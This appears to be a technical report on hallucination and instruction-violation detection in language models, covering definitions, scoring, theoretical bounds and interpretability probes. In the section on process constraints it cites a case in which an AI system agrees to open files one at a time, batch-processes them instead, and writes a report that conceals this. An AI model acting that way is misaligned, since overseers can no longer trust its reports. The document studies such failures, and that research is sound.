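# Detecting Unsupported Claims and Broken Instructions in Language Model Output Without Reference Answers

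## Unsupported statements, broken instructions and checks without reference data

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, a document or a set of instructions, it produces a fluent reply, but the reply can have two kinds of fault that readers can't detect from its fluency. It may contain a claim that nothing supports, or it may break an instruction, for instance by exceeding a word limit or mentioning a name that should have been left out. Most people who use such text have no correct answer to compare it with, since they would hardly need the model if they had one, so they have to find the faults some other way.

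For example, a company might ask a model to summarise a clinical trial report as JSON, a text format that other software can read, in at most 60 words and without naming the trial's sponsor. The model returns valid JSON and leaves the sponsor out, but the summary is 71 words long. It also gives the number of patients as 412 instead of 214 and adds that the drug has been approved in Japan, which is not in the report. A reader who sees only the summary has no reason to doubt either statement.

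### How a model produces text

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text. Suppose that after "The trial enrolled" a model gives 214 a probability of 0.7, 412 a probability of 0.2 and 241 a probability of 0.1. If the procedure picks in proportion to these probabilities, the text will say 412 in about one run in five.

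Users can often change the temperature T, a setting that raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, the probability of 412 drops to about 7%. As T approaches zero, the procedure always picks the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding. A low temperature makes a model more repeatable, but not more accurate. If 412 had been the most likely token, greedy decoding would print it every time.

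The probabilities come from training, which *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. The pretrained model is good at completing text but not especially good at doing what a user wants, so developers continue with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of instructions and suitable responses. The third stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and developers adjust the language model so that its responses get high scores from the second model.

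Plain generation has no step that compares a finished sentence with the world. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) traces false output to every stage, from gaps in the training data to the random choice of tokens at the end.

### What counts as a hallucination

A model's false statements are usually called hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines them as plausible but false statements, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, add that they are confident. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use confidence to distinguish hallucinations from other errors, because nearly everything a current model writes is plausible on the surface. A confident error gives the reader no warning to check it, unlike a wrong answer that openly expresses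 doubt or an abstention, in which the model declines to answer or says that it does not know.

Much of the research ignores this distinction. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own paper had done so. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore include many abstentions. In what follows, a hallucination is a confident statement that is false or unsupported by the model's evidence, so "I don't know" does not count as one.

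### True of the world and true to the source

Whether a statement is wrong depends on what it is compared with. Factuality is agreement with the real world, and faithfulness is agreement with a source that the user supplied. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source document that lists an album's title as "1988" when the title is "1989". A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful to the document but factually wrong, and correcting the title would make the summary unfaithful.

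In the trial summary, 412 contradicts the source. The Japanese approval is harder to classify, because nothing in the report supports or contradicts it and the drug may well have that approval. Huang and colleagues describe an older scheme in which an output that conflicts with the source is an intrinsic hallucination and an output that the source cannot verify is an extrinsic one. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps both terms but uses intrinsic to mean inconsistent with the input and extrinsic to mean inconsistent with the training data. By these definitions, a model whose training data end in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, because the answer, though out of date, is consistent with its training data.

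Bang and colleagues judge output against the model's input and training data because these are fixed, whereas factuality depends on an outside authority that people can dispute. This standard is sensible for a developer who wants to know what went wrong in training. It is much less useful to someone with a doubtful summary, who cannot search the training data and would not be helped by learning that an outdated statement agrees with it. Even the tests in *HalluLens* assume that most advanced models have Wikipedia in their training data.

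Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to settle such disagreements by making the standard explicit. The evaluator must specify a reference world (a document, a database, the state of a web page), the part of it that the model could see, and a rule for conflicts between sources. The evaluator then breaks the output into single factual claims and marks each one true, false or unknown against the reference world. The output hallucinates if at least one claim is false. Their opening example is a model that has read "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This reply is an error if the reference world is the passage, but not if it is the real world.

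Under this scheme, with the report as the reference world, the trial summary's "412 patients" is false and its "approved in Japan" is unknown. Liu and colleagues do not want evaluators to treat unknown claims as hallucinations automatically. But a company that asked for a summary of the report has good reason to object to the claim about Japan, even if it is true. Such a claim is an unsupported statement, meaning that neither the supplied documents nor the available evidence backs it, whether or not it is true.

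### Kinds of constraint

A constraint is a requirement in the prompt that the output must meet. A constraint violation is an output that fails to meet at least one constraint. Papers differ widely in how they classify constraints. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines 21 constraints for business writing and classifies a ban on certain keywords as "lexical", while *STAIF* (2026) classifies exclusions as content constraints. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) puts length in its own category. Most of what users ask for falls into five kinds of constraint.

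| Kind | Example | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Reply in JSON that fits a given schema | A program that parses the output |
| Length | At most 60 words in all | A program that counts |
| Wording | Do not use the listed keywords | A program that searches the text |
| Content | Support every significant claim with a reason | A person or a judge model |
| Process | Open each file individually, without scripts | A record of what the system did |

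A verifier program is ordinary code that returns pass or fail for one constraint. A judge model is a language model that assesses another model's output. Many papers, among them *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), distinguish hard constraints, which code can verify, from soft constraints, which need a judgement about meaning. The distinction is not always clear. Code can check "Do not name the sponsor" by searching for the company's name, but a summary that refers to "the Swiss maker of the drug" would pass that search and might still reveal the sponsor.

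Process constraints fit neither class well. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) treats the method of reasoning as a soft constraint, which works as long as the method is visible in the text. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, describes a case where it is not. An auditor tells an AI system to open fifty files one at a time, and the system agrees but then processes them in a single batch. Its written report could be the same either way, so only the log of its actions shows that it broke the instruction.

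Papers also differ on how to score an output that meets some constraints and fails others. *Replay Failures as Successes* uses a strict rule that counts an instruction as followed only if the output satisfies every constraint. Purpura and colleagues report the share of constraints met. The trial summary is valid JSON and names no sponsor but exceeds the word limit, so it fails under the strict rule and scores 67% under the other. Software that rejects any entry over 60 words would reject the summary, as the strict rule does.

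Purpura and colleagues point out that a model can be accurate but break its instructions, or follow them and still be wrong. The two failures overlap when the prompt asks for claims to be supported. One of their 21 constraints requires the model to back every significant claim with a reason or evidence within the text, so leaving such a claim unsupported violates the constraint even if the claim is true.

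### Whether a broken instruction is a hallucination

Huang and colleagues class a broken instruction as a faithfulness hallucination, even when the output is true, because they think an output should be faithful to the user's instruction, among other things. In their example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies in English that the capital of France is Paris. *HAD* (2025) extends this to outputs with the wrong format, length, subject or tone, and *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts an output as a hallucination if it fails to meet a single requirement. *HalluScan* (2026) treats "instruction hallucination" as a separate category from factual and faithfulness errors. By these definitions, the eleven surplus words in the trial summary are a hallucination.

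*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) gives the most exact definition of this failure, which it calls intent hallucination. The paper breaks a query q into a set of constraints, C(q) = {c₁, …, cₖ}, each a short statement of one thing the response must address. Ideally, the model draws its response from the distribution P(· | C(q)), which depends only on those constraints. In practice, it may respond as if it had received a different set, Ĉ(q), with a constraint missing or altered. Intent hallucination is the resulting deviation from the ideal response, and it can occur even when every statement in the response is accurate.

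Hao and colleagues distinguish two forms. In omission, the model drops a constraint. For example, a user asks for three explorers from Spain who sailed around the globe, and the list includes Magellan, who was born in Portugal. In misinterpretation, the model responds to something that is not in the query. For example, a user asks for a summary of an article but forgets to attach it, and the model writes one anyway. Whether an answer counts as an omission can depend on how the query is read. Magellan sailed under the Spanish flag, and some users would have accepted him. The invented summary is a much clearer fault, and it is also an unsupported statement because the model had no article to summarise.

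However, an evaluator cannot observe Ĉ(q) and has to infer it from the response, which the paper does with a score built on the constraints. A model might also retain the 60-word limit but miscount. Its constraint set would then be correct, so under a strict reading of the definition, the 71-word summary would violate a constraint without being an intent hallucination.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, reserve "hallucination" for a wrong picture of the world. By their definition, an AI agent hallucinates when it clicks a button that does not exist, but makes an instruction-following error when it understands the page correctly and ignores the goal. They favor the narrower use partly because different faults need different remedies. Better documents may well correct the patient count, but there is no reason to expect them to shorten the summary. The faults also need different checks, since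 detecting an overlong summary requires a word count rather than evidence about the trial. The narrower use is more helpful for choosing a check, but the wider use is common enough that readers should look up which definition is used for any reported figure.

### What a check can use when no correct answer exists

Reference data are correct answers or good example texts that people prepared in advance. A reference-free check must use something else, and what it can detect depends on what it uses.

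Some checks use only the instructions and the output. For the trial summary, a verifier program can parse the JSON, count the words and search for the sponsor's name in a fraction of a second, but it cannot detect that 412 is wrong. A judge model given the same material might find a contradiction within the summary or recall something about the drug, in which case it relies on whatever it retained from training.

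Other checks use the model that wrote the text. One is to run the same request ten times and see whether the answers agree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures this with semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and computes −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. With natural logarithms, the result is 0 if all ten answers have the same meaning, about 0.61 if seven are "214" and three are "412", and about 2.3 if all ten are different numbers. Another check uses the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as likely falsehood, from these activations. It requires access to the model's internals and usually labelled training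 examples, but not the answer to the question being checked.

The remaining checks compare the output with evidence, either user-supplied documents or search results. They usually split the text into claims and test each one. Comparing the summary with the trial report can catch the wrong patient count and flag the Japanese approval, and a search could then establish whether the approval is real. These checks depend on the evidence being correct. If the report had misprinted the number of patients, a summary that repeated the misprint would pass.

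*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes these evidence checks as reference-based, along with any other check against external evidence. It reserves "reference-free" for methods that use only the model, such as repeated answers, confidence estimates and probes. This report uses the term more broadly and calls a check reference-free if nobody had to prepare the correct answer beforehand.

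### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps detect only errors that vary between answers. Farquhar and colleagues use the term confabulation for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes the answer. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. Their definition explicitly excludes errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from bad data.

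Kim and colleagues call a confident error a confabulation if no rephrasing or change of instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer, and a semantic illusion if some variation does. The sotorasib error is therefore a confabulation in the 2024 paper but a semantic illusion in the 2026 one, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both. The 2024 sense is still in use, for example in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*.

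The two senses are not complete opposites, because Farquhar and colleagues consider whether the answer changes, while Kim and colleagues consider whether it is ever right. OpenAI reports asking a chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and getting three different wrong titles. These answers are confabulations in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, and also in Kim and colleagues' sense if no other wording of the question produces the correct title.

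An unstable error is a wrong answer that changes when someone repeats or rephrases the question, as with the three titles. A persistent error is a wrong answer that the model repeats however the question is worded. Persistence is relative to the number of attempts, since one more rephrasing might have changed the answer.

### How to measure a check

To test a check, researchers need to know which outputs are faulty, so they label a collection of outputs and hide the labels from the check. Recall is the share of faulty outputs that the check flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are faulty. Many detectors return a score instead of a verdict. The common measure for these is the AUROC, the chance that a random faulty output scores higher than a random sound one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

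To know what to expect from a check, a user needs the base rate as well as these numbers. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are faulty before any check. For example, a check might flag 80% of faulty outputs and, by mistake, 10% of sound ones. Among 1,000 outputs with a base rate of 10%, it flags 80 of the 100 faulty outputs and 90 of the 900 sound ones, for a precision of 47%. At a base rate of 1%, it flags 8 faulty outputs and 99 sound ones, and precision falls to 7%. Farquhar and colleagues describe the AUROC as capturing both precision and recall, which is a little loose. It reflects recall and the rate of false alarms, and both can stay the same while precision falls sharply.

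Test collections often have a much higher base rate of errors than ordinary use. Qiu and colleagues observe that natural hallucinations are infrequent and costly to label, so they planted errors in sound texts and paired each faulty sample with a sound one. Half the samples in such a collection are faulty, so the imaginary check would reach a precision of 89% on it.

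## Mathematical results on why models state falsehoods and what a check can detect

How often a model states falsehoods depends partly on its training data. For one kind of fact, theorists have derived a lower limit on that rate that holds even when the training data contain no errors. Similar arguments show limits on what a detector can learn from correct examples alone, or from a model's repeated answers.

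### Calibration and facts that appear once

Predictions are calibrated when their probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call a language model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with probability z appear, on average, in a share z of naturally occurring text. Pretraining favours calibrated models because it rewards accurate prediction.

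For some facts, accurate prediction leads to false statements. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People often write such sentences, so a good predictor has to give them some probability. But no rule determines which are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so a new sentence of this kind generated by a model will almost certainly be false.

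How often this happens depends on the missing mass, which is the probability that a fresh piece of text contains a fact absent from the training data. Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing comes close to it: the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With M for this share and n for the number of training documents, Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

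hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n.

The last two terms are small when the training set is large and false statements far outnumber facts. If half of all lunch reports appear only once, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the lunch reports it generates.

The theorem assumes that training documents are sampled independently, contain at most one fact each and contain no falsehoods. It also assumes that there are no prompts and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. Kalai and Vempala stress that it gives no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear many times, or for errors in arithmetic. The theorem also does not cover summaries of a supplied document, such as the trial summary with the wrong patient count, because a system could compare each summary with the document and discard the bad ones.

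Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between hallucination and facts seen only once in training. They used very simple models that generate each item in a film record from only the item before it. They trained each model on 10,000 records and varied how often records repeated. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the hallucination rate to stay below the share of once-seen facts.

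They then made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating some training examples. In T5-Small, a small language model fine-tuned on invented biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, late repetition made hallucination worse, and early repetition reduced it by only 8 to 10%. The experiments support the link between rare facts and false output, but they used small models and tidy artificial data, and the effect of repetition depends on the architecture.

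### Generation as a classification problem

In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues extend this result to prompts, abstentions and other kinds of error. They do so by connecting text generation to a yes-or-no problem they call "is it valid", in which a classifier has to tell whether a text is valid or an error. Half the time the text is a valid one from the training distribution, and half the time it is an error picked at random from all plausible errors.

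Any language model can serve as this classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. Let |E| be the number of possible errors and |V| the number of valid texts. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

An invented example illustrates the symbols. There are 1,000 people, and for each person there are 365 possible statements of the form "this person was born on that date". The training data cover 800 of the people. The model gives the true statement about each of those 800 a probability of 1/1,000 and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all the statements about the other 200.

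| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| V | The valid texts | 1,000 true statements |
| E | The errors | 364,000 false statements |
| p | The distribution of training text, which gives errors a probability of zero | 1/1,000 for each true statement |
| p̂ | The model's distribution | 1/1,000 for each of 800 true statements, 1/365,000 for each statement about the other 200 people |
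| err | The probability that the model generates an error | 0.199 |
| err_iiv | The share of texts that the classifier gets wrong | 0.1 |
| T | The texts with a model probability above 1/364,000 | The 800 true statements |
| δ | The gap between the total probabilities that p̂ and p give to T | 0, because both give it 0.8 |

The classifier accepts the 800 true statements and rejects everything else. Its only mistakes are rejecting the other 200 true statements, which make up a fifth of the valid half of the problem, so err_iiv is 0.1. By the theorem, the error rate is then at least 0.2 − 0.003 − 0, or about 0.197, just under the actual rate of 0.199.

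The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. An error above the threshold has a model probability of more than 1/|E| but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the classification problem, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. If δ is small, the texts below the threshold have about the same total probability under the model as they do in real text. The valid ones can account for very little of the model's total, since there are at most |V| of them and none has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the rest must fall on errors.

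The term δ measures miscalibration at a single threshold. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of all texts above the threshold up or down would reduce the training loss, so pretraining tends to make it small. The theorem is consistent with a model that makes no errors because it answers "I don't know" to everything. In the birthday example, that model's δ would be 1, which would reduce the lower limit to just below zero.

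Some errors arise because a model cannot represent a pattern, even with plenty of data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Whether a sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the previous two words are "out of", so the model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

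The inequality holds for any model but is informative only when errors far outnumber valid texts and δ is small. Training after pretraining often violates the second condition. Kalai and Vempala reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining and noticeably worse calibrated after reinforcement learning. The theorem therefore explains why a pretrained model makes errors, but it does not give the error rate of a finished chatbot.

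### When 20% of birthdays appear once

Suppose the training data in the birthday example consist of 1,609 statements drawn at random from the 1,000 true ones. On average, about 200 people will not appear and about 322 will appear exactly once. Those 322 statements are 20% of the 1,609, the same as the share of people who are missing. Turing's estimate therefore uses the share of statements that appear once to estimate the share of birthdays missing from the training data. The model does not necessarily get the once-seen birthdays wrong.

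Kalai and colleagues use this to prove a bound for arbitrary facts, again with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here sr is the singleton rate, the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data divided by N, the number of training examples. min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the lower limit is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. The article's statement that a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays is therefore an approximation for very large training sets. With only 1,609 examples, the third term is almost 2, which makes the limit negative and therefore uninformative.

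Kalai and colleagues also show that the limit cannot be raised much, because an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model with an error rate close to the singleton rate. They assume that the correct answers are random and independent of one another, that each has a single wording, and that future questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Country capitals appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem does not predict errors about them. Book and article references probably have a low singleton rate too, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor internal representation, rather than missing data, causes these errors.

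### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers try to remove these errors after pretraining and judge their progress with benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability q of being right has an expected score of q, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is better whenever q is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little.

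In their results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, but it abstained on 63.2% and was wrong on 20.8%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini first, because accuracy counts a wrong answer the same as an abstention.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess has an expected score of q − L(1 − q). This is above zero only if q(1 + L) > L, so a model should answer only when

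q > L/(1 + L).

The threshold is 50% when L = 1, 75% when L = 3, and 90% when L = 9. With a penalty of 1, o4-mini scores about −56 points per 100 questions on SimpleQA and GPT-5-mini scores about −5, which reverses their ranking. Both would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Examiners have long used such penalties, but benchmarks usually apply them without stating them in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which include the scoring rule in the prompt. For example, a correct answer might score 1 point, an error −3 and an abstention 0. Scoring an abstention 0.75 and an error 0 would be equivalent, since under either rule a guess is worthwhile only if q is above 0.75. The same model can then guess freely in a quiz and abstain when errors are heavily penalized.

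Open rubrics also show whether a model adjusts to the penalty for errors. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. Under stated penalties of 3 and 9, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero because they answered too many questions on which they had too little chance of being right. In the same study, a simple two-answer consistency check no longer lowered a model's score when the prompt stated the rubric.

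Elementary mathematics proves that guessing maximizes a test-taker's expected score, but not that leaderboards are the main reason models guess. To support that further claim, Kalai and colleagues rely on the plausible premise that developers choose data, methods and models by benchmark scores. They also concede that users rarely state a penalty in ordinary prompts, so a model that handles open rubrics well might still misjudge the stakes of a real request.

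### Detection from correct examples and from labelled errors

The classification result makes judging text no harder than generating it, but whether automatic detection is easy depends on what the detector has to learn from, as Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) show in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*.

In their setup, a "world" is a set of true statements. The detector has a list of possible worlds but is not told which one is real. At each step it receives one more true statement, and it can check whether the language model can produce particular statements. It then guesses whether the model produces any falsehoods. The detector succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on, whatever order the true statements arrive in. Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists exactly when some algorithm can work out which world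 is real from true statements alone. Dana Angluin had already proved in 1980 that this is possible only for a limited range of lists of possible worlds.

For example, let statement k be "the drug is safe at k milligrams". In world n, only the first n statements are true, and in one further world the drug is safe at every dose. The language model asserts that every dose is safe. Suppose an adversary repeatedly shows the detector statement 1. World 1 might be the real one, so the detector must eventually report a hallucination. The adversary then repeats statement 2 until the detector reports a hallucination again, then statement 3, and so on forever. Over this infinite sequence, the adversary shows every statement, so the real world is the one in which every dose is safe and the model makes no errors. Yet the detector reports a hallucination infinitely often and never settles on the correct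 verdict.

Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which world i contains the multiples of i, and they state that no detector exists for it. This appears to be a slip, because once the number i has appeared, the greatest common divisor of the numbers shown so far is i, which identifies the world. The theorem does not depend on the illustration.

Hallucination detection becomes possible when the detector also receives labelled errors. Suppose it receives every possible statement in some order, each labelled true or false. It reports no hallucination until it finds a statement labelled false that the model can produce, and then it reports one. If the model can produce any falsehood, the detector will reach one after a finite time. If the model can't, the detector is right from the start. This works for every countable collection of worlds.

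Karbasi and colleagues see these results as support for training on expert feedback. That is reasonable as a general lesson, but the positive theorem is weaker than it may sound because it relies on a list that eventually labels every statement, which amounts to an answer key. The theorem does not show that a detector can learn from a few thousand labelled errors and then recognise new ones, as a probe must, and it sets no limit on the time or number of labels needed. Both theorems also assume error-free data and no prompts, and they concern whether a model ever produces falsehoods, not whether a particular sentence is false. The negative theorem does not apply to someone who can compare the trial summary with the report.

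### Errors that a model always repeats

A check that uses only the agreement among a model's answers cannot distinguish a consistently repeated error from a consistently repeated correct answer. If one model correctly answers "214" ten times and another incorrectly answers "412" ten times to the same question, the answers agree completely in both cases. Semantic entropy, for instance, is zero for both. The check must therefore treat both models the same way, so it can flag the error only by also flagging every correct answer that a model repeats just as consistently.

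If 40% of a model's errors are persistent, a check that passes unanimous answers therefore has a recall of at most 60%. Asking the model more times helps catch unstable errors but not persistent ones. A wrong answer that a model gives 90% of the time has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of appearing in all of ten independent attempts. If the model gives it 99% of the time, the chance is about 90%.

The birthday theorem predicts errors that a check that compares repeated answers can catch. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday spreads its probability over hundreds of dates, so two attempts will rarely agree. Errors that recur across attempts are more likely to come from a falsehood in the training data, a poor representation, or later training that concentrates the probability on one wrong answer.

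### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can be free of hallucination. They treat a model as a computable function from questions to answers and suppose that each question s has exactly one correct answer, f(s). They list all the models in some computable collection, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂, …, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂, …. Then they construct f so that the correct answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the answers of all earlier models, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

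The argument applies to any architecture and any amount of training data, and Xu and colleagues infer that a model cannot eliminate its own hallucinations by checking itself. However, they chose f to make the models fail, and it may have nothing to do with what people ask. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, question whether this inevitability matters in practice. A model can give wrong answers to infinitely many questions and still rarely be wrong, if those questions are rarely asked. For example, if the first question on a list is asked with probability ½, the second ¼, the third ⅛ and so on, all the questions after the thirtieth together have a probability of less than one in a billion. Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem does not apply once a model gets information about the right answers from outside its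 training examples, such as from a database.

Another reply is that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable for this reason, and Kalai and Vempala also warn against reading their theorem as a proof of inevitability. Xu and colleagues anticipate this objection. They write that a model may decline any number of questions, but as soon as it answers one that its training data do not cover, the answer is wrong for some possible f. That is true, but a user cares about errors in the actual world, where the answer may well be right.

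*Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that a program that never answers a yes-or-no question wrongly may have to abstain even on questions that have answers. Consider a formal theory that contains enough arithmetic for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. Some of its statements are provable, some are refutable and some are neither. Suppose a program answered "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, and could abstain on the rest. Its "yes" answers would form a computable set that contains all the provable statements and none of the refutable ones, and a classical theorem of logic rules out any such set. A program that always replies and never errs must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory can prove or refute.

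Imamura notes that this is a worst-case result and gives no estimate of how often real systems hallucinate. The result does not apply to simpler theories such as Presburger arithmetic, which deals only with addition and whose statements can all be decided by an algorithm. Xu and colleagues still list Presburger arithmetic among the problems on which current models are bound to fail, because any such algorithm needs enormous time on some statements. A model could still avoid answering these statements falsely by abstaining.

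OpenAI has the stronger argument under the definition used here, which does not count "I don't know" as a hallucination, because a program that prints stored correct answers and otherwise abstains never hallucinates. But such a program is of little use for new questions. A model that tries to answer them needs some way to recognise when it is likely to be wrong, and the theorems do not establish how well a model can do this on the questions people ask.

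### Broken instructions

None of these results explains why models break instructions, such as by writing a 71-word summary when the limit is 60. Kalai and Vempala's theorem and those of Karbasi and colleagues do not include prompts, so there are no instructions to break. Imamura considers only yes-or-no questions. Xu and colleagues assume that each prompt has a single correct output, but many summaries could satisfy a word limit.

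The classification theorem of Kalai and colleagues comes closest to covering broken instructions, because it allows prompts and leaves open what counts as an error. Its error set E could include every summary that exceeds a word limit. But the singleton result would not carry over, since a word limit is a simple rule, not an arbitrary fact that might be missing from the training data. The general inequality would show only that a calibrated model will write overlong summaries if it is bad at distinguishing them from summaries within the limit. It would not explain why the model is bad at this distinction, or why a model that can count words correctly might still exceed the limit. The grading argument does not explain overlong summaries either, because on a test that scores compliance, they earn no more points than an abstention.

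## Experiments inside the model: causes of both failures and probes that detect them

Researchers with access to a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, can read and change every intermediate result of its computation. This lets them study more directly why a particular model makes up a fact about one athlete but responds "I don't know" about another, or why it uses a word that the prompt forbids, which the theorems do not explain.

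Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token by a list of several thousand numbers, called its hidden state, and updates this list in a few dozen successive layers. In each layer, attention first assigns earlier tokens weights that add up to one and uses these weights to bring in information from those tokens. A feed-forward network then processes each token's hidden state separately. After the last layer, the hidden state of the latest token determines the probabilities for the next token.

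A pattern in the hidden states that correlates with errors may be enough to detect them, but it doesn't show what causes them. To test whether the pattern is a cause, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes too.

### Signals for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signals that separate names a model has learned about from names it has not. They asked two versions of Gemma 2, a family of fairly small Google models, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then took the hidden state at the last token of each name and applied a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

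x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction, each a is its strength, b is a constant, and most of the strengths are zero. For every direction, Ferrando and colleagues compared the share of known names on which it was active with the share of unknown names. A few directions were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown names, across all four kinds of name. The direction that best identified unknown names was active on Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, and on altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

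To test whether these directions affect the model's decision to answer, they added a multiple of one direction to the hidden state while the chat version of the smaller model answered 100 questions about unknown names. With the "unknown" direction added, the model declined nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the weights so that no part of the model could write to the "unknown" direction, refusals dropped sharply. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

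This is evidence of cause, but the added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state. They therefore show the effect of a very strong intervention and don't measure how much the signal contributes in ordinary use. Removing the direction is better evidence of that contribution because it adds nothing artificial. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

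The direction seems to work through attention. Each layer's attention is split into units called heads, some of which copy facts about a name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced the weight these heads gave to the name, even when the name was known.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of internal features that leads the model to say "I don't have enough information" is active by default for any question, and features for familiar names suppress it. The model therefore answers questions about Michael Jordan but declines those about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model quite consistently answered that Batkin plays chess. The model can also make up an answer without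 this intervention if a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model has learned nothing else about the person. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts.

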